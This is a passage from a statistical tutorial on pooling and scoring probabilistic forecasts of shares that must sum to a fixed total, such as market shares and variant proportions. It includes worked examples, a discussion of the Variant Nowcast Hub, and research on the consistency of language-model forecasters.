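The direction $v$ determines which parts gain and which lose, and $\Delta$ is the size of the full shift. The gate $w_t$ rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. Suppose we start from Forecaster 1's row, and a change in the market will eventually triple the ratio of "everyone else" to each named company. The share of "everyone else" then rises from 10% to 16% when the gate is halfway open, and to 25% when it is fully open.

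Katz, who works at Airbnb, tested the gradual model on data from the Covid-19 pandemic about how far ahead customers book. The data divide bookings into ten groups by the number of months between the booking and the date on which the company records its fee as revenue. Over 28 forecasts in four regions, the model's 80% intervals contained 79.6% of the outcomes, compared with 66.1% for a model that treated the break as an instant jump and 53.6% for a model without a break. But the date of the break was known, and the shift to shorter times was still under way when the test ended. On data about the length of stays, where part of the change reversed, the jump model's coverage was slightly closer to 80% than the gradual model's. In simulations where 80% of the shift reversed, the gradual model's coverage fell to about 73%.

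### Mixing simulated splits

The linear pool of several distributions is a mixture. To draw a split from it, one picks a forecaster at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then draws a split from that forecaster's distribution. If each forecaster supplies 1,000 simulated splits and the weights are equal, the organiser only has to put them all in one file. Every split adds up to 100, so the pool is coherent whatever distributions the forecasters used.

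Forecasters who treat the parts separately may supply simulations in which the parts don't add up to the total. Zhang, Panagiotelis and Kang (2023), in *Discrete forecast reconciliation*, study how to correct this when the outcomes are counts. Suppose exactly one of two companies will win a contract, and separate forecasts give A a 70% chance and B a 50% chance. If the two outcomes are treated as independent, there is a 35% chance that both win and a 15% chance that neither does. The analyst could discard these impossible outcomes and rescale the other two, which gives A 70% and B 30%. The analyst could instead move the probability of the impossible outcomes to the nearest possible ones. Dividing it equally gives A 60% and B 40%.

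Zhang and his co-authors prefer moving the probability, and choose how much goes where by minimising error on past forecasts. They argue that this can also correct mistakes in the original forecasts, such as a false assumption of independence. For shares, the simplest equivalent is to repair each simulated split with one of the methods for single forecasts, as Wickramasuriya describes for time series.

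The variance of a part's share in the linear pool has two components:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i w_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i (\mu_i - \mu)^2.$$

The first is the average of the forecasters' own variances. The second is the variance of their means, which measures how much they disagree.

### Multiplying densities

The geometric pool of probability densities is usually called the *logarithmic pool*. It multiplies the forecasters' densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. With Dirichlet distributions, multiplying the densities averages the exponents of each share, so the pool is another Dirichlet distribution with parameters

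$$\alpha_j = \sum_i w_i \alpha_{ij}.$$

*LLM-Prior* (2025) derives this for the Beta distribution, which is the Dirichlet distribution with two parts.

Suppose Forecasters 1, 2 and 3 each have a Dirichlet distribution with their row as the mean and a concentration of 20. Their parameters for company A are 10, 6 and 4, which average 6.67. Averaging the parameters for all four parts gives 6.67, 6, 3.33 and 4, which add up to 20. The two pools have the same mean split but very different spreads.

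| | A | B | C | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share, both pools | 33.3 | 30 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Standard deviation, linear pool | 15.9 | 12.1 | 8.5 | 16.3 |
| Standard deviation, logarithmic pool | 10.3 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

The logarithmic pool discards the disagreement between the forecasters, so its distribution is exactly as wide as if all three had given the average split with a concentration of 20. The two pools are close for C, on which the forecasters nearly agree, and far apart for "everyone else". Forecasters 1 and 2 each see about a 1% chance that small buyers will get more than 30% of the market, while Forecaster 3 sees an 82% chance. The linear pool gives a 28% chance and the logarithmic pool 13%.

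The linear pool also allows a less rigid dependence between the shares. Forecaster 2 gives both B and C more than the others do, so the correlation between B and C is −0.08 in the linear pool, compared with −0.29 in the logarithmic pool.

When concentrations differ, the logarithmic pool gives more influence to confident forecasters. If Forecaster 1 had a concentration of 100, the linear pool's mean for A would still be 33.3%, but the logarithmic pool's mean would be 42.9%. This makes sense if Forecaster 1 knows more, but not if Forecaster 1 is overconfident. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) considers choosing the weights that make the pooled distribution as uncertain as possible, which would usually reduce an overconfident forecaster's influence.

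As with probabilities, updating on news before or after logarithmic pooling gives the same result if the weights add up to 1. This applies to shares here because a full distribution, unlike a point forecast, can be updated. For Dirichlet distributions, merging two parts before or after pooling also gives the same result, because merging adds their parameters.

### Averaging quantiles

A third method averages the forecasters' quantiles, so the pooled 90th percentile for company A is the average of their 90th percentiles for A. This gives A the same mean as the other pools and, in the running example, a standard deviation of just under 10 points. But the method handles one part at a time, so it doesn't produce a distribution over splits.

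Quantiles of different parts don't generally add up to the total, and averaging them across forecasters can create a worse problem. For example, two forecasters might each think that two splits of a total into three parts are equally likely.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster, one split | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| First forecaster, the other | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Second forecaster, one split | 50 | 10 | 40 |
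| Second forecaster, the other | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Averaged lower value | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Averaged upper value | 50 | 45 | 45 |

After averaging, A is equally likely to be 30 or 50, and B and C are each equally likely to be 15 or 45. The means are 40, 30 and 30, which add up to 100, but no combination of the possible values does. The closest sums are 90 and 110. So no joint distribution over splits that add up to 100 can have these distributions for A, B and C. The linear pool instead gives each of the four original splits a 25% chance.

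### Whether to keep the disagreement

In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) suggest choosing a method based on why the forecasts differ. The linear pool suits forecasts that each describe a possible future. Quantile averaging suits forecasts that are noisy estimates of the same distribution, because averaging should cancel out the noise. The logarithmic pool also suits the second case, but it gives confident forecasters more influence.

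Suppose Forecaster 3 expects a new financing scheme to open the market to small buyers, and Forecasters 1 and 2 expect it to fail. One side will turn out to be right, so the pool should keep both possibilities. If all three had instead read the same order books and guessed slightly differently at the missing entries, their disagreement would have little to do with the market itself, and the linear pool would be too wide.

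The linear and logarithmic pools are both too wide if the forecasters have independent evidence. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between agents who process the same data and agents who process different data, and concludes that no single pooling rule is best everywhere. If the three forecasters all started out thinking every split equally likely, and then each saw separate evidence, the right method is to multiply their densities without reducing the exponents. The parameters become 18, 16, 8 and 10, and A's mean share is 34.6%, with a standard deviation of only 6.5 points. Treating three readings of the same report as independent evidence would make the pooled distribution far too narrow.

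How much the forecasters disagree can show whether they are overconfident. The squared error of an average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their means. If their stated uncertainty is right, the average squared error should match their average variance over many forecasts. For company A, the average variance is 98 squared points, but the variance of the means is 156. The average forecast would then have a squared error of −57, which is impossible. This could happen by chance in a single round, but if a panel regularly disagrees this much, its members are too confident. To be consistent with the disagreement about "everyone else", they would need a concentration of 6 or less, instead of 20. The linear pool is the safer choice for such a panel.

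### Pools that are too wide or too narrow

A linear pool of calibrated probabilities is underconfident, as an earlier section mentioned. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proves the same for full distributions. If the forecasts differ and each has the right width, the pool is too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends the result to several quantities at once and shows why the effect is so large. Disagreement widens the pool and makes its average more accurate, so the gap between its stated and actual uncertainty is twice the disagreement.

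In one of Krüger's examples, three forecasters each see a different clue about the same number. Each forecast has an average variance of 3.5, which is correct given the clue that forecaster saw. The linear pool has an average variance of 4.17, but the squared error of its mean is only 2.83. Quantile averaging keeps the variance at 3.5, which is closer to 2.83 but still too wide. A forecaster who saw all three clues would have a variance of 1.5.

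Forecasters are often overconfident, and then the extra width of a linear pool helps. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) evaluated projections of Covid-19 in the United States from four to nine modelling teams per round. In weeks when the teams' assumptions were still plausible, a typical model's 95% intervals contained only 40% of the actual case numbers. The intervals from a linear pool that left out the highest and lowest values contained 79%. This pool did better than both the full linear pool and a pool of median quantiles, but its intervals were still too narrow. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that a linear pool can stay overconfident when the experts are too alike, because there is little disagreement to widen it.

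The evidence from other fields is mixed. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, describe studies of macroeconomic surveys that favour averaging quantiles and studies of expert judgement that favour the linear pool. Research on electricity prices has supported both. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise that moves gradually from one method to the other, using a single setting that analysts can tune on past forecasts. Like quantile averaging, it applies to one quantity at a time.

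Krüger also pooled forecasts of two measures of US inflation from a survey of professionals and a statistical model. Disagreement between the survey and the model made up 7% of the pool's uncertainty about the current quarter on average, but 47% in late 2008 and 52% in the second quarter of 2020. In both cases, the survey was closer to the truth because the professionals had more recent information. A wider pool was better than the model alone, but an organiser who knew why the two disagreed would have given the survey more weight.

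An organiser who has a record of past forecasts can check how often outcomes fell within the pool's intervals. If 80% intervals contain far fewer than 80% of outcomes, the pool is too narrow. Without a record, a linear pool of simulated splits is a good default for shares, because it is always coherent and forecasters are more often too confident than too cautious.

### Shares of an uncertain total

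An organiser may also want amounts, such as each company's spending in dollars. *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* mentions the practical choice between modelling shares alone and modelling them together with their total. As the first section showed, the mean share times the mean total gives the mean amount only if the two are uncorrelated. If $S_i$ is the share of part $i$ and $T$ is the total, the exact formula is

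$$E(S_i T) = E(S_i)\,E(T) + \mathrm{Cov}(S_i, T).$$

For example, suppose that a boom and a slump are equally likely.

| | A | B | C | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in a boom (%) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | $150 billion |
| Share in a slump (%) | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | $50 billion |
| Mean share times mean total ($ billion) | 30 | 30 | 15 | 25 | 100 |
| True mean amount ($ billion) | 35 | 30 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 100 |

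Multiplying the means understates A by $5 billion and overstates "everyone else" by $7.5 billion. The amounts still add up to $100 billion, so checking the sum won't reveal the errors. They always cancel because the shares add up to a constant, so their covariances with the total sum to zero.

Pooling can create a correlation between the shares and the total even if no forecaster believes in one. Suppose Forecasters 1, 2 and 3 expect totals of $120 billion, $100 billion and $80 billion, and each thinks the shares don't depend on the total. Their mean amounts for company A are $60 billion, $30 billion and $16 billion, which average $35.3 billion. Pooling the shares and the totals separately and then multiplying gives $33.3 billion, which is lower because the forecasters who expect more spending also expect A to get a larger share of it.

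The organiser can solve this by asking each forecaster for simulated pairs of a total and a split, and keeping each pair together in the linear pool. The organiser can then multiply the total by the shares in each pair and calculate means, percentiles or other statistics from the resulting amounts. An analyst who prefers a formula can model the logarithm of the total and the log-ratios with one joint normal distribution, which includes the correlations between the total and the shares.

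If the share and the total are independent, the variance of the amount is

$$\mu_S^2\sigma_T^2 + \mu_T^2\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_S^2\sigma_T^2.$$

For a total with a mean of $100 billion and a standard deviation of $20 billion, A's spending has a standard deviation of $17.6 billion with the linear pool's shares and $12.4 billion with the logarithmic pool's. If the total were certain, the figures would be $15.9 billion and $10.3 billion. In this example, the choice of pool affects the standard deviation more than the uncertainty about the total does.

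## Scoring forecasts of a split

An organiser who has a record of forecasts and outcomes can test the pooling methods from the earlier sections. The test needs a *score*, a formula that calculates a penalty from a forecast and an outcome, so lower scores are better. Different scores favour different forecasts, so the choice of score can change which pooling method appears best.

### What each score rewards

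Suppose again that the rows of Forecasters 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely scenarios, and that a forecaster who knows this must publish one split. The best split to publish depends on which score is used.

Squared error and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from outcome to forecast are both Bregman divergences. For any of these, the expected penalty has two terms:

$$E[D(X, f)] = E[D(X, \mu)] + D(\mu, f),$$

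where $\mu$ is the mean split. The forecast $f$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $f = \mu$. Both scores therefore reward the mean split, which here is the linear pool. The direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence matters, because the divergence from forecast to outcome rewards the rescaled geometric mean instead.

The *Aitchison distance* compares the ratios between parts. Its square is

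$$\sum_i \left( \ln\frac{f_i}{x_i} - m \right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the average of $\ln(f_i/x_i)$ over the parts. Average squared Aitchison distance is smallest at the rescaled geometric mean, which here is the geometric pool. The distance is infinite or undefined if any share is zero. If one company installs nothing, nobody's forecast gets a usable score. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from outcome to forecast has a problem only when a forecaster gives zero to a part that ends up with a positive share.

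Expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast for each share is its median, but the medians need not add up to the total. The table gives each forecast's average score over the three scenarios, with shares in percent.

| Forecast | Squared error | Kullback-Leibler | Squared Aitchison | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 411 | 7.9 | 0.66 | 33.3 |
| Geometric pool | 423 | 8.2 | 0.63 | 33.3 |
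| Medians, rescaled | 491 | 10.2 | 0.73 | 33.3 |

As an earlier section showed, absolute error is the same for all three splits but lower, at 26.7, for the medians without rescaling. An organiser who scores by absolute error and accepts forecasts that don't add up to the total therefore gives forecasters a reason to submit them.

Now suppose the outcome is 47, 28, 12 and 13. The linear pool's errors are −13.7, 2, 4.7 and 7, and their squares add up to 262. Its Kullback-Leibler score is

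$$47\ln\frac{47}{33.3} + 28\ln\frac{28}{30} + 12\ln\frac{12}{16.7} + 13\ln\frac{13}{20} = 4.7.$$

The geometric pool does better on both scores, with 245 and 4.2. The rescaled medians have the worst average on both, but they do best here, with 147 and 2.7, because the outcome is close to Forecaster 1's scenario, in which small buyers get little.

Counting how often each pool wins can also mislead. The geometric pool has a lower squared error than the linear pool in two of the three scenarios, by 32 and 83 points, but its average error is higher because it is 151 points worse in the scenario where small buyers do well. If outcomes kept coming from these scenarios, the organiser would need almost 300 of them before the linear pool's average advantage was twice its standard error.

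### The energy score

A full forecast is a distribution over splits, and its score should also depend on its spread. A *proper* score is one that forecasters optimise, on average, by reporting what they believe, and it is *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. The most common choice for several quantities at once is the *energy score*, which Gneiting and Raftery proposed in 2007:

$$ES(F, y) = E\lVert X - y \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2} E\lVert X - X' \rVert.$$

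Here $y$ is the outcome, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast $F$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is straight-line distance. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. The second term rewards spread. Without it, a forecaster would do best by naming a single split.

Suppose a forecast consists of three equally likely draws, the rows of Forecasters 1, 2 and 3, and the outcome is again 47, 28, 12 and 13. The distances from the draws to the outcome are 6.0, 22.5 and 38.4, which average 22.3. The distances between the draws are 25.5, 42.4 and 35.4. Two independent draws are the same row a third of the time, so their average distance is 23.0. The energy score is 22.3 minus half of 23.0, or 10.8. A forecaster who gave the linear pool with certainty would score 16.2, because that forecast has no spread to subtract.

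If the three rows are a small sample from a wider distribution, the average distance between draws should exclude each draw's distance to itself, which lowers the score to 5.1. This correction makes little difference with thousands of draws, but an organiser should use it when comparing forecasts with different numbers of draws.

### Scores that ignore dependence

Many studies score each part separately and add up the results. The usual score for one quantity is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which is the energy score with a single part. Katz and Maierhofer scored their renewable energy forecasts with a version of the energy score that replaces straight-line distance with the sum of absolute differences. This version equals the sum of the CRPS values for the seven energy sources.

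With three or more parts, this kind of score can't show whether a forecaster has understood how the parts move together. Suppose two forecasters each give three equally likely splits among A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast P | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Forecast Q | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Suppose forecasts P and Q both give each of three companies an equal chance of a share of 50, 30 or 20. Scoring each company's share separately and adding up the scores gives P and Q the same total whatever happens. But P gives company A a two-thirds chance of beating company B, and Q gives it one third. If P is right, the energy score, where lower is better, averages 12.5 for P and 15.8 for Q. With only two companies, forecasts that agree on each share must be identical, because one share determines the other.

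P and Q even have the same correlations, because the variances of three parts with a fixed total determine their covariances. With four or more parts, two forecasts can be identical for each individual share and still have different correlations. They can therefore differ on the combined share of A and B, which matters to a supplier that serves both.

### How well the energy score detects wrong dependence

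Statisticians disagree about whether the energy score is sensitive enough to catch such errors in practice. Pinson and Tastu argued in 2013 that it is not. As Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) recount in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, the score changed by only 7% in their worst case, when a forecaster mistook a perfect correlation for none. Scheuerer and Hamill found the same weakness with more quantities and proposed the *variogram score* in 2015:

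$$VS(F, y) = \sum_{i,j} \left( |y_i - y_j|^p - E|X_i - X_j|^p \right)^2.$$

It compares the gaps between parts in the outcome with the gaps the forecaster expected. The power $p$ is usually 0.5, 1 or 2.

Ziel and Berk (2019) defend the energy score in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*. They repeated the 2013 experiment, in which two quantities have a joint normal distribution and the forecaster gets only the correlation wrong. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecaster said 0.3, the energy score rose by only 5%, while the variogram score rose by 25%. But they argue that the right test is whether the difference between two forecasters' scores is large compared with its random variation, which the Diebold-Mariano test measures, rather than how much a score changes in percentage terms.

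The energy score did well by that test. With 512 forecasts and a true correlation of zero, its test statistic was about 4 or more when the forecast correlation was −0.5 or lower, or 0.4 or higher. A value above 2 is usually enough to call a difference significant. The variogram score's statistic reached about 4 at correlations of −0.5 or lower, or 0.6 or higher. The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses only means and covariances and is ideal for normal distributions. Its statistic reached that level at −0.4 or lower, or 0.4 or higher.

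Alexander and colleagues tested the scores on harder cases by fitting eight models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, treating each model in turn as the truth, and simulating 5,000 outcomes at a time. They then counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome. When the true model had changing correlations, this happened 31% to 32% of the time with the variogram score at $p = 0.5$ and about 39% to 42% with the energy score. With the variogram score at $p = 2$, a wrong model scored better at least half the time.

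The two studies address partly different questions, because the models in the financial study also differed in their forecasts for individual series. The 2025 weather study *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* describes the energy score's sensitivity as still under discussion.

None of these simulations had a fixed total. The variogram score can't detect an error that raises every part by the same amount, but with a fixed total this doesn't matter, because a coherent forecast can't contain such an error. However, the variogram score gives P and Q identical scores, because the gaps between companies have the same sizes in both. Ziel and Berk point out that it is proper but not strictly proper. The energy score is the safer main score for splits, with the variogram score as an extra check on correlations.

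Neither will help much when there are few forecasts. The test statistic grows with the square root of their number, so an error that gives a value of 4 with 512 forecasts gives about 1 with 32.

### Why the log score fails for incoherent forecasts

The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecaster gave to the outcome. It works well for comparing two coherent distributions, and dropping one part from both doesn't change which one scores better. But Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues prove in *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2020, journal version 2023) that it is improper for comparing coherent forecasts with incoherent ones, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true distribution can improve the expected score by reporting a different one.

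Suppose a forecaster knows the true distribution over splits, but adds a small random error to "everyone else". The total then has a normal distribution around 100% with a standard deviation of $s$. This multiplies the density at every possible outcome by

$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

With shares as fractions and $s = 0.01$, the factor is about 40, so the score improves by 3.7 whatever the outcome. With $s = 0.001$ it improves by 6.0, and the gain grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. If the organiser writes the same shares as percentages, $s = 0.01$ becomes $s = 1$, the factor is 0.4 and the score gets worse by 0.9. The result depends on the units because the two densities aren't comparable. The coherent forecast spreads its probability over three dimensions, since three shares determine the fourth, while the incoherent one spreads it over four.

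Panagiotelis and colleagues recommend the energy score because it is proper for this comparison. An organiser can also repair all the simulated splits and then compare densities. Even then, the log score is unsuitable when a company may end up with exactly zero, because a Dirichlet density at zero is usually either zero or infinite.

Panagiotelis and colleagues also used the energy score to choose the weights for a repair, picking those that would have scored best on past data. In a test on 170 daily forecasts of Australian electricity generation, this method was clearly the best when the original forecasts wrongly assumed independent, normally distributed errors. When the original forecasts were more realistic, a plain least-squares repair did best.

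### The Variant Nowcast Hub

Since October 2024, the US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub has collected weekly forecasts of splits. Research teams estimate what share of Covid-19 infections each variant causes in each state, for every day from 31 days before the deadline to 10 days after it. They estimate the recent past because laboratories often take weeks to report genetic sequences. MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) describe the project in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*.

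The Hub had to solve three problems that also arise in forecasts of market shares:

- **Choosing the parts.** The parts are clades, groups of related viruses that have a common set of mutations. Each Monday, a program picks up to nine of the most common ones. A clade must make up at least 1% of US sequences in at least one of the last three full weeks. All the rest go into "other", so there are never more than ten parts. A fixed rule makes the choice transparent, and the cutoff spares teams from modelling many tiny clades.
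- **Scoring against a noisy outcome.** Nobody observes the true shares, only the sequences that laboratories report. If a state reports three sequences for a day, the observed share of a clade can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.
- **Handling reclassified variants.** Scientists often split an existing clade in two after the forecasts are in.

The Hub waits 90 days and then counts the sequences for each state and day. Each team has submitted 100 simulated splits, each of which must add up to 1. To account for sampling noise, the Hub draws 100 random sets of counts from each split, with the same number of sequences as the real data. It then compares these 10,000 simulated sets with the real counts using the energy score. A team that correctly gives a clade 30% therefore isn't penalised for failing to predict sampling noise, which has a standard deviation of 26 points with three sequences and 2.6 points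 with 300.

Some teams submit only a mean split, which the Hub scores with the Brier score. The Hub leaves out days for which some sequences had already arrived by the deadline, because teams could otherwise improve their scores by copying those early figures.

The counts are simulated as if laboratories sequenced a random sample of infections. MacArthur and colleagues suggest that teams who think some clades are underreported may want to adjust their forecasts to match the reporting. The Hub therefore rewards forecasts of the reported data, which may differ from the truth. Similarly, when an analyst's estimate is used as the outcome of a market forecast, the score rewards matching that estimate.

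To handle reclassified variants, the Hub labels every sequence with the classification in use on the forecast date, even if the sequence arrived later. *Retrospective evaluation of variant forecasting models* (Bakis, Magee and Olesen, 2026), a paper from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives an example. A forecast made on October 1, 2024 would be scored in mid-January 2025. Scientists named five new clades in between, two of them only three days after the forecast. Without the old labels, forecasters would lose points for failing to predict naming decisions. The equivalent for market shares is to score a forecast on the list of companies from the forecast date, even if two of them have since merged.

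### A baseline that was hard to beat

MacArthur and colleagues compared five models from the Hub's first season, October 2024 to June 2025, with a baseline that pools sequences from the whole country and gives every state the same forecast. Most did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse.

The scores are ratios to the baseline's score, so a ratio below 1 beats the baseline. Outside California, no model beat the baseline on the Brier score. The closest had a ratio of 1.003, though its ratio on the energy score was 0.99. In California, two models that the state's health department built from its own data had Brier ratios of 0.98 and 0.99. The department had more sequences than the other teams and got them sooner.

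The most likely reason for the baseline's success is a lack of data. From September 2024 to mid-June 2025, California supplied 9,220 sequences, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska supplied one each. With so few sequences, a model of local trends mostly fits noise. The baseline has done worse in more recent forecasts, so its lead may not last.

In *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (2026), MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues got a different result for August 2022 to August 2024. They tested 12 models that share information across states. These models beat a baseline on both the energy and Brier scores, by the most in states with the most data. Laboratories reported about 2,900 sequences a day in 2022 and about 265 in 2024, which may explain much of the difference in results. But they made the forecasts after the fact and used the clade labels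 of November 2024 throughout, so the test was less realistic than the Hub's.

### Ensembles of similar models

Bakis and colleagues argue that pooling may do little to improve variant forecasts over those of the individual models, because there are too few types of model. Five of the six models that teams had described to the Hub by late July 2025 were versions of multinomial logistic regression. Bakis and colleagues recommend comparing models to find where each one fails and then improving them.

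This fits the last section's formula, in which averaging reduces the squared error by the variance of the forecasts, so it gains almost nothing when the models nearly agree. However, Bakis and colleagues didn't test an ensemble. The Hub has produced one since July 2025, but MacArthur and colleagues left it out of their evaluation because it started after the first season.

Bakis and colleagues compared three models of their own on three dates, using the energy score, the average absolute error and the coverage of 89% intervals. The measures sometimes led to different conclusions. For the two later dates, the two more complex models had intervals that were much too wide, which neither the energy score nor the average absolute error would show.

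They also note that none of these measures addresses the common question of whether and when a new variant will become dominant. In early 2022, a model that treated each state separately completely missed the rise of a new Omicron variant in Arizona, but an overall score may not show such a failure. An organiser with simulated splits can take the fraction of draws in which a variant's share exceeds 50% as a forecast probability and evaluate it with the Brier score.

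### Choices that change the ranking

Merging parts of a split can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose the outcome is 47 for A, 28 for B, 12 for C and 13 for everyone else. One forecaster gives 47, 28, 4 and 21, and another gives 51, 24, 12 and 13. Their total squared errors are 128 and 32. If the organiser merges C with everyone else, the first forecaster's two 8-point errors cancel, and the totals become 0 and 32.

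Merging parts can also make a score worse. The linear pool is too high on both C and "everyone else", so merging them raises its squared error from 262 to 327. The Kullback-Leibler divergence never rises when parts merge, and here it falls slightly, from 4.67 to 4.64. Panagiotelis and colleagues point out that including subtotals in the energy score can change which method scores best. The organiser should therefore fix the list of parts and subtotals before collecting forecasts, as the Hub does with its rule.

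The weight a score gives to small shares matters just as much. In the next table, Forecast R is wrong about two small shares and Forecast S is wrong about two large ones.

| | A | B | C | Everyone else | Squared error | Kullback-Leibler | Squared Aitchison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 60 | 25 | 14 | 1 | | | |
| Forecast R | 60 | 25 | 11 | 4 | 18 | 2.0 | 1.65 |
| Forecast S | 65 | 20 | 14 | 1 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

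R does better on squared error, but S does better on the other two scores because R's forecast for "everyone else" is four times too high. Squared error suits an organiser who cares about points of market share, while Aitchison distance suits one who cares about proportional errors. With Aitchison distance, though, the error on one tiny part can determine the whole ranking.

The energy score also gives most weight to the largest series. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) avoids this in its tests on real data by dividing each series' CRPS by that of a benchmark and taking the geometric mean of the ratios. This gives all series equal weight, but scoring each series separately ignores the dependence between them.

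The same problem arises when an organiser averages scores across places. The Hub calculates energy scores from counts, so states with more sequences have more influence on the average. When MacArthur and colleagues instead divided each forecast's score by the baseline's score and then averaged the ratios, the individual models did slightly better. They warn that such ratios are not proper scores, even when they are calculated from proper scores.

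Finally, every comparison should include a simple baseline, and the natural one is the last known split. It always adds up to the total, needs no modelling and is hard to beat when shares change slowly. Katz and Maierhofer compared their Dirichlet model with two simple baselines, one repeating the latest month's split and the other repeating the split from the same month of the previous year. The table gives the average errors of their forecasts, where lower is better.

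| | Aitchison error, 1 month | Aitchison error, 6 months | Aitchison error, 12 months | Summed CRPS, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet model | 0.080 | 0.130 | 0.162 | 0.0084 |
| Repeat the latest month | 0.114 | 0.281 | 0.148 | 0.0120 |
| Repeat the same month last year | 0.145 | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.0120 |

In forecasts twelve months ahead, copying last year's split beat the Dirichlet model on Aitchison error but did worse on summed CRPS. A copied split has no spread, so a fairer baseline would add spread, for example by applying past changes in the log-ratios to the last known split. Repeating the latest month did badly at six months because energy shares are seasonal, so the baseline should use a split from the same time of year as the outcome.

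The last known split is a poor baseline when it is a noisy measurement. MacArthur and colleagues decided against using it because a state's latest figures may rest on a handful of sequences. Beating a poor baseline proves little, and Bakis and colleagues had this problem with a baseline that keeps every share constant. It was particularly poor in early 2022, when one Omicron variant was rapidly replacing another, and this made the other models' relative scores look better. Publishing the raw scores next to the relative scores lets readers see whether a good relative score reflects a good forecast or a bad baseline.

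## How consistent AI forecasters are and what improves them

Researchers can't score a forecast of next year's market shares until the year is over, but they can check a forecaster's consistency immediately by asking it related questions and seeing whether the answers fit together. AI forecasters suit this test because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply, in separate sessions where they can't see their other answers. So far, researchers have tested probabilities of events, such as the chance that a stock will fall tomorrow, but not forecasts of shares. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to a fixed total, as shares must, but findings about one may not hold for the other.

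### Checks that need no outcome

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), asked eight language models from that year sets of logically related questions and checked the answers against ten rules. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Another is that the probability of two events both happening must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

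They measured each violation with a version of the Dutch book, as the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose opening prices are the model's probabilities. If the model gives an event probability $a$ and its opposite probability $b$, the profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

This is zero when $a$ and $b$ add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed on 58% of the pairs from forecasting platforms.

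More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the rule. For the rule about two events both happening, the correlation between violations and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The second rule is closer to requiring shares to add up to a fixed total, so a small excess over that total may be a poor guide to accuracy. The comparison also covers few models, and better models tend to do better on every test.

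Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts the answers to make them consistent. This repair made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it used, but not reliably on other rules, and it did not reliably make them more accurate. This doesn't contradict the theorem about repair, which concerns the total penalty over all the related questions, not the penalty on the one question of interest.

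### The profit from betting against a model

A fixed list of rules can miss a contradiction that involves many answers at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead test all the answers together. They treat each probability $p_i$ as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if event $i$ happens, and have a computer find the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit:

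$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i \left( M_i(\omega) - p_i \right).$$

Here $b_i$ is the number of tickets bought on event $i$, or sold if $b_i$ is negative, and $M_i(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens under outcome $\omega$ and 0 if it doesn't. The limit on the total stake keeps the profit finite. The result is called the *arbitrage profit*, and it is zero exactly when the answers are coherent.

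In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and 38.33% that it would be between 0 and 1. It gave 81.67% to the whole range from −1 to 1, although the two parts add up to 78.33%. Suppose a ticket on each range pays $1 if the return falls in it, and the model's probability is the ticket's price. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range makes 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

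The arbitrage profit is also the smallest number of points by which every answer must be allowed to move for the set to become coherent. Read as probabilities, Forecaster 4's row of 45, 35, 25 and 15 gives a profit of 5 cents, because selling a quarter of a ticket on each buyer collects 30 cents and pays out 25. Additive repair of the same row moves each part by 5 points.

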